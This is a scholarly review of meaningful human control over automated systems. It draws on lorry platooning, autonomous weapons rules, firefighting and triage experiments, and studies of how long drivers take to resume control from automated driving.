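The drunk-driver example behind the tracing condition provides a further argument. *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (Agule, 2016) quotes the principle that Fischer and Ravizza use for such cases. People can be responsible for what they do when they can't respond to reasons if, while they still could, they did something that they could reasonably be expected to know might lead them to act in that state. Fischer and Ravizza's driver, Max, drinks until he is almost oblivious to his surroundings and kills a child at a crossing. If Max is responsible, perhaps a driver who knowingly switches on an unreliable autopilot is too.

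The person who sets the autonomy level may not need to predict the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Because that person knows the method is random, they have to answer for the result.

### Why it might not be

The coin toss also shows the weakness of the argument. The person who tosses the coin controls whether chance decides, but not which side comes up. Similarly, someone who sets a machine's autonomy level may be responsible for letting it decide without controlling what it decides.

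*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) applies the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control to commanders. A person controls whether an outcome occurs if they can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if they gave it, and would not occur if they didn't. By this definition, a driver who switches on an autopilot controls whether the car keeps to its lane, if the autopilot does so reliably. The driver does not control whether the car hits a motorcycle, because in most similar situations there would be no collision. Himmelreich allows that a commander may control only the probability of an outcome, so the driver might still control the risk of a collision.

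The comparison with Max, the drunk driver, is also imperfect because he can't respond to reasons by the time he hits the child, whereas a driver who has switched on an autopilot may be sober, alert and able to brake. If they see the danger and do nothing, they are responsible for that failure, and we don't need to trace their responsibility back to the choice of setting. The argument from drunk driving matters mainly when the person who set the autonomy level can no longer step in.

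Agule thinks the principle is wrong even then. Odysseus had good reason to have himself tied to the mast while his ship passed the Sirens. If his helplessness had led to some later wrong, he would have been unlucky but not blameworthy, yet the principle would expose him to blame. Agule prefers the simpler view that people are responsible for the earlier choice and its foreseeable results. On this view, Max is still to blame because drinking that much was reckless.

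The simpler view seems better for autonomy settings. Suppose a rescue-robot operator lets the robot drive itself because the radio link is failing and people are trapped. She knows it might knock something over, and it does. It would be odd to treat her like Max. We should ask whether her choice of level was careless, given what she could have known. She may still owe others an explanation, which is a weaker kind of responsibility than blame.

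### A lorry driver's choice

An invented example helps show which features of a setting matter. Ana is a lorry driver who can join a platoon, a line of lorries in which the followers automatically copy the leader's speed and steering. In the basic version, her lorry follows two seconds behind the one ahead, or about 44 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. She decides on each trip whether to join, and she can leave at any time. She knows from her training that the lorry won't react to objects that fall into the gap.

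A ladder falls into the gap and Ana's lorry hits it. She knew about this weakness and had time to brake, so it is fair to hold her responsible. Her control comes partly from the setting and partly from her ability to supervise it.

Now suppose that nobody told Ana about fallen objects, and she reasonably assumed the lorry would brake for them. She made the same choice, but she had no reason to watch for a ladder in particular. Agule cites a similar case, in which a driver in Minnesota said that prescribed medicine had incapacitated him. The court ruled that he could be excused if the medicine had made him temporarily insane and he neither knew nor had good reason to know that it would.

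This suggests that the setter needs to know what the setting does. One objection is that nobody can foresee everything a machine will do. Philosophers have debated the same difficulty using Manuel Vargas's example of Jeff, who at 15 makes himself a jerk to attract girls and years later sacks some employees in a despicable way. He seems responsible for the sackings, but he couldn't have foreseen them at 15. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that it was enough that he could have foreseen treating some people badly. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, raises the difficulty again with cases in which people seem responsible for more than they could have foreseen.

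For Ana, "the lorry doesn't brake for fallen objects" is about right, because knowing this could have changed her choice of level or where she looked. "Something may go wrong" is too broad, since it is true of every journey, and "a ladder will fall off near Utrecht on Tuesday" is far too narrow.

Ignorance isn't always an excuse, either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check a system before becoming locked into it, and that designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. Ana should have known about the weakness if it was on the first page of her manual, but someone else is at fault if it was in a software file she couldn't open.

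**An unusable manual option.** In the next case, Ana has her training back, but the gap is shortened to 0.3 seconds, which is less than seven metres. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) discusses this gap. It saves fuel by reducing air resistance, but it is shorter than a basic human reaction time, and the lorry in front blocks most of the view. Ana still has a brake pedal, but it is useless against a sudden hazard. She can still leave the platoon at the next exit, so the same manual option is usable for one decision but not for another.

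Ana still needs a usable alternative to have control over emergency braking, even though she knew about the gap when she joined, just as Odysseus knew about the ropes. Her knowledge is a good reason to hold her responsible for joining, but it doesn't give her that control. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the leading driver should handle sudden evasive action, because that driver can see the road and has more chance to intervene. Control then depends on the leader, and Ana's setting determines only whether she relies on him.

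In the two-second gap example, Ana's employer might instead choose the setting, requiring her to join a platoon on every motorway trip and holding her responsible for whatever happens. Calvert and colleagues describe a similar mismatch between control and responsibility. John is leading a platoon to Rotterdam's port and deliberately passes the signposted exit without telling anyone. Some of the drivers behind him grab the wheel and leave in time. The others follow him and get stuck in a provincial town, and their boss, Mr Bos, sacks them, reasoning that they were sitting at the wheel and could have turned it.

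Calvert and colleagues reply that the following lorries were designed to carry out John's plan instead of their own drivers' plans, so those drivers may not be fully responsible for the route. They add that even the drivers who left in time were only lucky and not in meaningful control. That seems too harsh, since those drivers noticed the problem and acted on it. However, their lorries would have carried them past the exit if they had been a few seconds slower.

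Responsibility should therefore match power, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule requires. Ana's freedom to resign gives her power over where she works, not over how the lorry drives. This answers an objection Mr Bos might make, that drivers accept the rules when they accept the job. A better objection to the rule is that people could escape responsibility by giving power away. To prevent this, we should count both the power they had when they made that choice and the power they had left. Ana never had a choice of autonomy level, so more of the responsibility belongs to her employer. If the employer doesn't know about fallen objects either, nobody both has the power to set the level and understands what it does.

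**A setting that nobody reviews.** Finally, suppose Ana freely chose "always join" on her first day, three years ago. The manufacturer has since updated the software, and the lorry now changes lanes by itself. She can cancel the setting whenever she likes, but nothing has prompted her to think about it. Her choice was informed when she made it, but the lorry behaved differently then.

Revoking a setting does little good unless it is done in time, so the person needs some occasion to consider it. Ana would soon learn to dismiss frequent reminders without reading them, so it would be better to ask her again when something relevant changes, such as the software or the kind of road. Some settings are useful only because the person can't revoke them. Odysseus, for example, would have untied himself if he could. But he needed the ropes only until the ship had passed the Sirens, and a setting that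 nobody can revoke should likewise at least expire.

### The commander who loses contact

Ana's cases suggest that setting the autonomy level is meaningful control when the person setting it knows what the setting does, has a usable alternative, can revoke the setting in time, and bears responsibility that matches their power. A commander who sets a weapon's limits and then loses contact with it meets some of these conditions but not others.

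Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours, searching for enemy radars and attacking them without further human intervention. Suppose a commander limits such a weapon to attacking radar transmitters in one valley for two hours, then loses contact with it after ten minutes. The enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school, and the weapon attacks it while staying within every limit the commander set. The commander understood the weapon, chose freely and accepted responsibility, but could not cancel the attack when the situation changed.

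Tighter limits can partly make up for this. If the commander had fired several missiles at a particular line of tanks, losing contact would have mattered much less. The missiles might coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would still attribute the choice of targets to the human who launched them. The narrower the limits, the more the commander decides what the weapon does, rather than only allowing it to decide.

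Britain's Brimstone missile falls between these cases. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has drawn. It can't loiter, so to avoid wasting the missile, the operator needs to believe the box contains valid targets before firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but conclude that the weapon, not the operator, in effect chooses the target. An earlier Brimstone could operate only in this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a human select the target with a laser.

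### Who controls the person who sets the level

Ana may choose the level, but her employer decides whether she can, the manufacturer decides which levels exist, and a regulator decides which ones the manufacturer may sell. If her choice counts as control only when someone else controls her, that person needs a controller too, and so on without end.

In principle, the regress can stop with Ana. A machine needs a human to control it because it can't be responsible for what it does, but Ana can be responsible for her own choices. If she meets the four conditions, her choice is hers even if nobody else controls it.

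In practice, the operator depends on other people to explain the system to her and give her a manual option that works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this as a second-order responsibility to make it possible for the operator to be responsible. If a pilot can't avoid an accident because an engineer or inspector neglected that duty, responsibility may trace back to that engineer or inspector. The danger is that each person assumes someone else has checked that the operator has what she needs.

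Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to map all these people. The user and the machine are at the centre, with a remote supervisor close by. Designers, manufacturers and trainers are further out, followed by regulators and then society. People who are not operating the system can change it between uses, for example by revising the software or retraining users, which Calvert calls distal updating. Accidents and complaints feed back to society and regulators, who can press for further changes.

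Other researchers also look beyond the operator. Ekelhof, whose work Calvert discusses, argues that military control is spread across a decision-making process and need not involve a direct link to the weapon. Verdiesen and colleagues divide oversight of weapons into technical, social and governance layers, each of which applies before, during and after deployment. Calvert also counts certification as a form of human control, because the certifier helps decide what a system may do.

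This usefully corrects the idea that only the person at the controls matters, but influence is not always control. A regulator who bans gaps of less than one second can reliably prevent Ana's lorry from following at 0.3 seconds, which meets Himmelreich's definition of control. Society's influence is much looser. Calvert accepts that public pressure often needs a trigger, such as the system's own performance, and by then the accident may already have happened. His framework also draws together earlier theories without testing whether such arrangements keep anyone in control.

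### Rules agreed in advance

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose taking much of the choice of autonomy level away from operators. In their model for weapons, rules agreed in advance fix the minimum human role for each kind of use. These rules must preserve three functions. A human must be able to prevent a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack (the "fail-safe actor"), must be in a position to bear criminal responsibility (the "accountability attractor"), and must make the decisions about people's lives and property (the "moral agency enactor").

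Each rule sets the minimum human control required when a weapon is used in a particular way. The requirement depends on the mission, including whether it is defensive and whether the targets are people; where it takes place, especially whether civilians may be present; and how the weapon works. Loitering, learned behaviour and operation in swarms make a weapon harder to predict, so they require more human control.

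The "then" part uses five levels. At L1 a human finds and chooses the targets, and at L2 a human chooses from targets that a program suggests. At L3 the program chooses and a human must approve. At L4 the program attacks unless a human stops it, and at L5 no human is involved after activation. The default is L1 or L2, but states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

| Use | Minimum human role |
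|---|---|
| Any use without an agreed exception | Choose the target (L1 or L2) |
| Attack on targets that people selected during planning | Approve the attack, after confirming that nothing relevant has changed (L3) |
| Attack on people in a fully structured setting without civilians, such as the high seas | Approve the attack, after checking for anyone who is out of the fight (L3) |
| Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming shells | Supervise and be able to stop the attack (L4) |

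Amoroso and Tamburrini reject L5 even when a commander sets limits on place and time, unless they are so tight that the commander has clearly chosen the target. They restrict L4 because supervision can become a formality as weapons get faster. They also cite evidence that people trust machines too readily, especially when their only task is to override decisions the machine has already made. Ana has the same problem with the 0.3-second gap, but a mistake with a weapon could kill civilians.

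The model meets several of the conditions better than an operator's free choice would. An operator under pressure can't lower the level of human control to save time, and a commander can't quietly make a subordinate answer for a weapon that nobody can supervise. Amoroso and Tamburrini also require weapons to give operators understandable information and reasons for proposed attacks, and they want training to cover the weapons' limits.

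Rules written in advance can't cover everything, though. If a fishing boat enters an area that was empty when the mission began, the rule's condition no longer holds and the required level should rise. But someone or something has to notice the boat first, which is the recognition problem again. An operator at L3 might see it before approving the attack.

The regress also returns, because somebody has to control the people who make the rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the US defence department has its own policy on autonomous weapons but lets senior officials override it, so they want states to agree on exceptions together, under a treaty they accept is hypothetical for now. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and restricting the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is stricter,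 because it applies to any use that states have not explicitly exempted.

Since the rules set a minimum level of human control, they could leave operators some choice above it. A naval officer supervising a defensive gun at L4 could switch it to L3 when an unidentified aircraft approached, without waiting for states to agree on a new rule. But the rules wouldn't allow the officer to switch it to L5 at the end of a long watch.

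## Experiments that measure human control as autonomy varies

A naval officer supervising a gun can have every power the rules allow and still fail to use it. Only experiments can show whether people exercise the control a design offers them. When Methnani and colleagues connected variable autonomy with meaningful human control, they left such measurement for later, and few researchers have attempted it since. The main studies are Dutch and use simulated emergencies in which software makes some decisions and a person makes the others.

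### Counting hits and misses

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman suggested a way to score the human operator who supervises a robot. Their firefighting robot estimates how morally sensitive each decision is, based on whether it could affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The robot gives sensitive decisions to the operator and keeps the rest, but the operator can take back any decision it keeps. Each decision that the robot keeps has one of four results, named using terms from signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from background noise.

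| | Operator takes the decision back | Operator leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Morally sensitive decision | Hit | Miss |
| Other decision | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose the robot keeps 100 decisions, 20 of them sensitive, and the operator takes back 15 of the sensitive ones and 30 of the other 80. The hit rate, the share of sensitive decisions that the operator took back, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The true discovery rate, the share of interventions that were necessary, is 15 out of 45, or 33%.

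Verhagen and his co-authors put these ideas to five experts on meaningful human control, from engineering, law, human factors and computer science, in an online discussion of about 90 minutes. Two of them argued that the hit rate matters for control and the true discovery rate doesn't, because an operator who steps in needlessly still keeps responsibility. But an operator could get a perfect hit rate by taking back every decision, which defeats the purpose of letting the robot decide. That operator would also soon be overloaded. All five experts thought that misses caused by overload indicate a lack of meaningful control, so false alarms matter at least indirectly.

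The experts also wanted to know why an operator had missed something. If the robot gave no sign that a decision was sensitive, its designer may be at fault, whereas an inexperienced operator may need training. They did not accept a good outcome as proof of control, since an operator without control can be lucky. Operators in full control can also make mistakes. The paper therefore recommends running many simulated tasks and interviewing operators afterwards.

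### A simulated fire

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, followed this with an experiment on 72 people from their university and personal contacts, nearly all of them under 35. Each person supervised two software agents, one after the other, in a simplified burning office building seen from above. The agents searched 14 offices for victims and put out fires, and each task lasted up to 15 minutes.

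The team had four kinds of decision to make: whether to continue searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire, whether to evacuate a mildly injured victim before or after extinguishing the fire, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue someone critically injured.

To predict moral sensitivity, the researchers asked experts from the Rotterdam fire brigade which features of a situation mattered most. They then had 54 people rate example situations from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely sensitive), and fitted a linear formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. The formula for sending in a firefighter to rescue a victim was

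M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

where M is the predicted sensitivity and R is the number of minutes the building can still resist collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if they are far from it.

The less autonomous agent gave the human every decision with a predicted sensitivity above 3.5, and the more autonomous agent gave the human only those above 5.0. These thresholds lie on either side of 4.2, which the researchers treated as the appropriate point for a human to take over. That figure came from a second survey question, in which respondents rated how comfortable they would be with an agent making each decision, from −3 to +3. The line fitted to their ratings fell below zero at 4.2.

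The formula gives these results for a victim far from the source of the fire when the temperature is above the safety threshold:

| Minutes before collapse | Predicted sensitivity | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | By the comfort benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.47 | Agent decides | Agent decides | Agent should decide |
| 40 | 4.47 | Human decides | Agent decides | Human should decide |
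| 20 | 5.47 | Human decides | Human decides | Human should decide |

With 40 minutes left, a person supervising the more autonomous agent has to notice the problem and take the decision back. Participants could also give decisions to the agent, so both arrangements were mixed-initiative.

Every participant saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who was going to decide. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The researchers had written these consequences by hand, but a robot in a real fire would have to work them out itself and might get them wrong.

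### A score set by the weakest measure

Verhagen and colleagues scored control with five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and took the lowest as the final score. They adapted this rule from the cascade approach, which Calvert and others had developed to assess the tracing condition for automated driving. Two invented participants show how it works:

| Measure | How the researchers obtained it | Participant A | Participant B |
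|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Questionnaire on time pressure, overview and comfort with decisions | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Involvement | Questions about the fire and victims during pauses in the task | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Understanding of the agent | Questions about the agent's behaviour during the same pauses | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Interaction | Share of decisions left, taken back or given away correctly | 0.90 | 0.50 |
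| Moral responsibility | Ratings of how responsible the participant and the agent were for bad outcomes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| **Control score (lowest measure)** | | **0.45** | **0.50** |

Participant A does better than B on four of the five measures but gets a lower control score, because the lowest measure sets the score. The reasoning is that every measure is necessary, so feeling responsible doesn't make up for being unable to predict the agent. If A knew everything about the fire, the score would still be 0.45. If A's understanding of the agent rose to 0.80, the score would rise to 0.70, and operational control would become the lowest measure.

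This suits the theory of meaningful human control, which also treats its conditions as necessary, but it makes an individual's score sensitive to single mistakes. Participants answered eight questions about each agent's behaviour, so one wrong answer could lower the final score by 12.5 percentage points. The experts in the earlier discussion had objected that a single final score discards information, and preferred the separate measures. They also rejected a pass mark. Such a score can therefore show that people had more control with one design than with another, but not that either design secured meaningful human control.

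The five measures also mostly concern tracing, because they cover what the human knew, did and felt. They provide little evidence of whether the agent responded to the right reasons. If the formula for moral sensitivity had left out something important, such as a victim's chance of survival, a participant could still have scored well by following it.

### What changed when the agent was less autonomous

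The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The main comparison matched their expectations.

| Measure | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions the agent gave to the human | 70.62% | 18.58% | – |
| Average control score | 50.58% | 46.90% | F = 4.98, p < 0.05 |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 | F = 9.32, p < 0.005 |
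| Trust in the agent's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 | F = 0.89, p = 0.34 |
| Share of the agent's allocations left unchanged | Higher | Lower | F = 28.63, p < 0.0001 |
| Stated agreement with the allocations | Higher | Lower | F = 7.64, p < 0.01 |

The less autonomous agent gave people almost four times the share of decisions, but their control score was less than four percentage points higher. Part of that difference comes from the scoring. A participant who never changed the less autonomous agent's allocations got full marks for interaction, because that agent kept no decision above 3.5 for itself. An equally passive participant with the more autonomous agent missed every decision of 4.2 or higher that the agent kept. Interaction was the weakest measure in 18.92% of cases with the more autonomous agent and in only 1.37% with the less autonomous one. Leaving fewer errors for the human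 to catch is a real advantage, but establishing it didn't require an experiment with 72 people.

The less autonomous agent also had a drawback. Operational control, which includes time pressure, was the weakest measure in 26.03% of cases with that agent, compared with 12.16% with the more autonomous one. People with more decisions to make found it harder to keep an overview.

When the more autonomous agent kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or above, participants took it back only 26.99% of the time on average, even though they had a button for doing so and the agent had shown them the predicted sensitivity. An argument for variable autonomy that relies on supervisors to reclaim important decisions looks weak if they reclaim so few of them.

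Some of these "misses" may have been deliberate, though. In interviews, people who hadn't intervened mostly said they trusted the agent and found it competent, predictable and ethical. Someone who considers a decision and reasonably leaves it with the agent is exercising control, but gets the same score as someone who wasn't paying attention. The benchmark of 4.2 reflects the average comfort of a different group, so a participant who was comfortable at 4.5 wasn't necessarily wrong.

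Comfort is also an attitude, so Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons applies to it. People might be uneasy about an agent that decides well, or comfortable with one that overlooks something important. Verhagen and colleagues accept that nobody has an objective answer to when a human should decide. They argue that moving the benchmark would change little because it affects only the interaction measure. Their argument is right for trust and agreement but less convincing for the control score, because the interaction measure determined that score in almost a fifth of cases with the more autonomous agent.

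### Explanations and unnoticed differences

Participants took back more decisions when they saw the possible consequences than when they saw feature contributions or nothing extra. The difference was clearest with the more autonomous agent at sensitivities above 4.1, where the other two groups showed no upward trend. One participant who had seen the consequences said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". The overall association between explanation and behaviour was statistically clear but weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.086 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one).

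Explaining consequences did not significantly raise the control score (F = 1.76, p = 0.17), possibly because better interaction was offset by weaker operational control. Interaction was the weakest measure in only 4.00% of cases in the group that saw consequences, compared with 10.42% in the group that saw feature contributions and 16.33% in the group that saw no extra information. But operational control was the weakest in 24.00% of cases in the consequences group, compared with about 16% to 17% in the other groups. Participants who saw consequences handled more of the sensitive decisions, and the extra work probably made them feel less in control. An average of the five measures might have hidden this trade-off, so the separate measures are more useful here than the final score.

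Only 38 participants (52.78%) noticed a difference between an agent that gave them most of the decisions and one that gave them fewer than a fifth. Of these, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The data on agreement support this, but fewer than a third of all participants stated that preference.

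Nearly half of the participants noticed nothing, which is a problem for tracing because it requires someone to understand the system. Participants had only fifteen minutes with each agent, and a professional would have longer to learn how it behaves. Still, a supervisor who doesn't know how much a machine decides on its own has little reason to check those decisions.

The experiment also gives no evidence that more control leads to more rescues. Participants rescued most or all of the simulated victims with both agents, and the number rescued did not differ significantly between them. The researchers had deliberately made the task achievable, which left little room for a difference.

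### Triage in a pandemic

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, compared three ways of dividing medical decisions between a human and an AI. They ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared COVID-19 would leave them short of beds and the public was debating who should get one. Twenty-one people with no medical background played a doctor who had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and new patients kept arriving.

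Each participant first worked alone, then used the three team designs in random order:

- **Advice.** The agent gave statistics and a recommendation, and the human decided.
- **Divided patients.** The human and the agent each took some patients. The agent passed back patients whose scores were too close to separate, and alerted the human if a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than it would have chosen.
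- **Advance instruction.** The agent decided about every patient, using the guidelines and the values that the participant had stated beforehand.

The second design is the clearest case of variable autonomy, because decisions could move from the agent to the human during the task.

The researchers divided meaningful human control into three components. Subjective control is whether people feel in control and are content with the team's decisions. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow outside rules, in this case simplified triage guidelines. Moral control is the ability to make the team follow one's own values.

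| Component | Measure | Difference between the four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Self-rated control | Not significant (χ² = 6.17) |
| Subjective | Contentment with four earlier decisions | Not significant (χ² = 3.74) |
| Normative | Share of decisions that followed the guidelines | Significant (F = 18.79, p < 0.05) |
| Moral | Match between decisions and the participant's stated values | Not significant (F = 2.49, p = 0.09) |

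Overall, 54% of decisions followed the guidelines. The share was highest when the human and agent divided the patients between them, and second highest with the advice design. The agent working from advance instructions did not do significantly better than the participants had done alone. More of the simulated patients also survived with the first two designs, although the researchers don't claim that their model of patients' health was medically accurate.

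These results favour dividing the work, but they may not measure control. Participants had the most control when they worked alone and made every decision, yet that condition had the lowest share of decisions within the guidelines. Following a rule depends on skill and information as well as control. Participants also always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, as it did in the rescue-robot experiments.

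The standard for a correct decision came from one expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience, who judged each patient separately without knowing how many beds were free. Suppose a participant sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to keep the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker. That decision could count as a violation under the nurse's standard, even if it helped the team save more people. Van den Bosch and colleagues think that some participants did plan ahead in this way, but they couldn't confirm it with their design.

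The abstract reports that participants "were able to exercise more control" with advice or divided patients. That fits the guideline results, but neither measure of subjective control differed significantly between the designs. With only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. When the agent decided everything, participants liked the task less, found it less believable and reported a lower moral load, meaning less discomfort and effort over moral choices (χ² = 9.44, p < 0.05).

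The measure of moral control probably failed completely. Before using the agents, participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who got a scarce bed. The researchers wrote these answers into the agent's formula. For a participant who favoured older people, women, married people and care workers, a moderately ill, married 62-year-old nurse scored 2.6 and went to a ward if there was a bed. A single, male 28-year-old librarian with the same symptoms and fitness scored 1.2 and went home.

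The average match between decisions and values was close to zero in every condition, on a scale from −1 to +1. It was −0.14 even when the agent applied the formula to all the patients. If the measure couldn't detect values that the researchers had programmed into the agent, it was unlikely to detect them in a person's own choices. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the direct questions they used to measure people's values, which may not have prompted much thought. The shortage of beds may also have limited how much any preference could affect the decisions.

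Professionals might respond differently from these participants. A doctor could notice a bad recommendation that a layperson would accept, while a firefighter who had worked with a reliable robot for years might check it less. Neither experiment can show whether such differences exist. Participants in both experiments also knew that nobody would die and no inquiry would follow, so their ratings of responsibility carried no consequences.

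### Newer experiments

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) adopts the firefighting work's idea of combining ratings with recorded behaviour and applies it to driving. In a simulator, 24 drivers repeatedly overtook slower traffic while software controlled the speed and helped steer. On every automated drive, the software silently failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision, so the driver had to correct it.

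The study compared shared control of the steering wheel with traded control. Under traded control, the software gave up all steering authority once the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take it back after the driver had eased off for more than a second. After each drive, participants rated statements, including ones about whether they had enough control and whether the car understood their intentions.

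The more drivers and the software steered against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also described less control when the wheel resisted them, and more when gentle guidance matched what they wanted to do. Opposing forces on the wheel are a useful measure because a car can record them continuously, whereas drivers complete a questionnaire only after the drive. But the forces were correlated with a feeling, and a driver can feel understood by a car that is about to hit a motorcyclist. The researchers had also warned participants that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive, so participants were probably more alert than ordinary drivers. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

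Ratings of responsibility, which form part of the firefighting score, can also depend on how a system presents a choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) varied the number of actions that a support system let a human overseer choose from. This number significantly affected how responsible participants thought the overseer was (H = 98.87, p < 0.001), but ratings did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. People may feel responsible as soon as they have some choice, even if the system has removed the options that mattered, in which case a high responsibility rating would be weak evidence that they had much control.

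Records of what people do during a task could supplement such ratings. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes an experiment, not yet carried out, that would log transfers of control between a person and an AI system. The experiment would vary the task and use incentives to give participants' choices some consequence, while keeping the risk of harm low. Such a log could record when a supervisor took back a decision and what the system had shown them beforehand. Researchers would still have to ask supervisors whether they had considered the decisions they left alone.

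## What a handover costs the person who takes over

In the firefighting experiment, people watched the whole building on a screen and could take back a decision by pressing a button. A driver whose car has been driving itself may instead be reading a message when the car signals them to take over. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 36 metres in every second the driver takes to work out what is happening on the road.

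### From the alert to stable control

Suppose the car detects a stationary lorry in its lane and sounds an alarm. The driver has to hear the alarm, recognise it as a request to take over, and look up. They have to work out that the lorry isn't moving and whether the next lane is free, then choose between braking and changing lanes. They also have to put down the phone, reach the wheel and pedals, and brake or change lanes without hitting anyone else. Some of these steps overlap, and the physical ones can be slow. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and thinking about the warning.

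*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds two common meanings of "takeover time". Some researchers measure the time until the driver first touches the controls or presses a button to start manual driving. Others measure the time until the first conscious input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. A startled driver who jerks the wheel would also pass the steering threshold, so passing it doesn't show that the input was conscious.

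Neither measure includes the time the driver takes to regain stable control. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* therefore adds a stabilisation time, which ends when the car's sideways acceleration and rate of turn return to within normal limits. A published takeover time of three seconds may exclude time when the driver is still swerving.

The early and late steps also seem to depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner. But after accounting for drivers' spare mental capacity, it found that awareness explained little of how long the whole takeover took. Looking up at the road quickly is therefore weak evidence that the driver will soon be in control.

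### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and conditions, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have plenty of time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time doesn't necessarily mean they needed that long.

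By comparing conditions within the same study, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much particular circumstances mattered:

| Circumstance | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the hazard | Less time | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | Not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | +0.49 s |
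| Visual task, hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over | No request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration | Visual request only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

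These averages probably make takeovers look easier than they are. Only five of the studies used a real car on a road or track. The averages also exclude participants who never responded, who, along with the very slow responders, are the most likely to crash. Laboratory participants may also respond unusually promptly. In the simulator experiment in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers worked on a memory task at 100 km/h until a takeover request came seven seconds before a collision. The researchers had told them to drop the task immediately, an instruction that a driver halfway through an important email doesn't have.

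To convert a takeover time into a distance, divide the speed in kilometres per hour by 3.6 and multiply by the number of seconds. At 130 km/h, if the car doesn't slow down:

| Takeover time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (the average in the 129 studies) | 98 metres |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres |
| 25.7 seconds | 928 metres |

The last of these times is the longest that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded for non-urgent takeovers, in a range starting at 1.9 seconds. Wang and Zhou (2026) cite it in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, a study of takeovers on real roads. They collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems, which drivers have to supervise. They analysed 6,206 of these after removing cases in which the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction.

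Among takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, 65.6% began before the system switched off, usually by a fraction of a second. The danger often continued to grow afterwards. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, it fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than it had in the five seconds before. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to end, and roughly a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds.

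This shows that researchers should keep measuring after the moment of transfer, even when the drivers were supposed to be watching the road all along. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse. People often take over because they see a problem developing, and it might have developed further if the system had stayed on.

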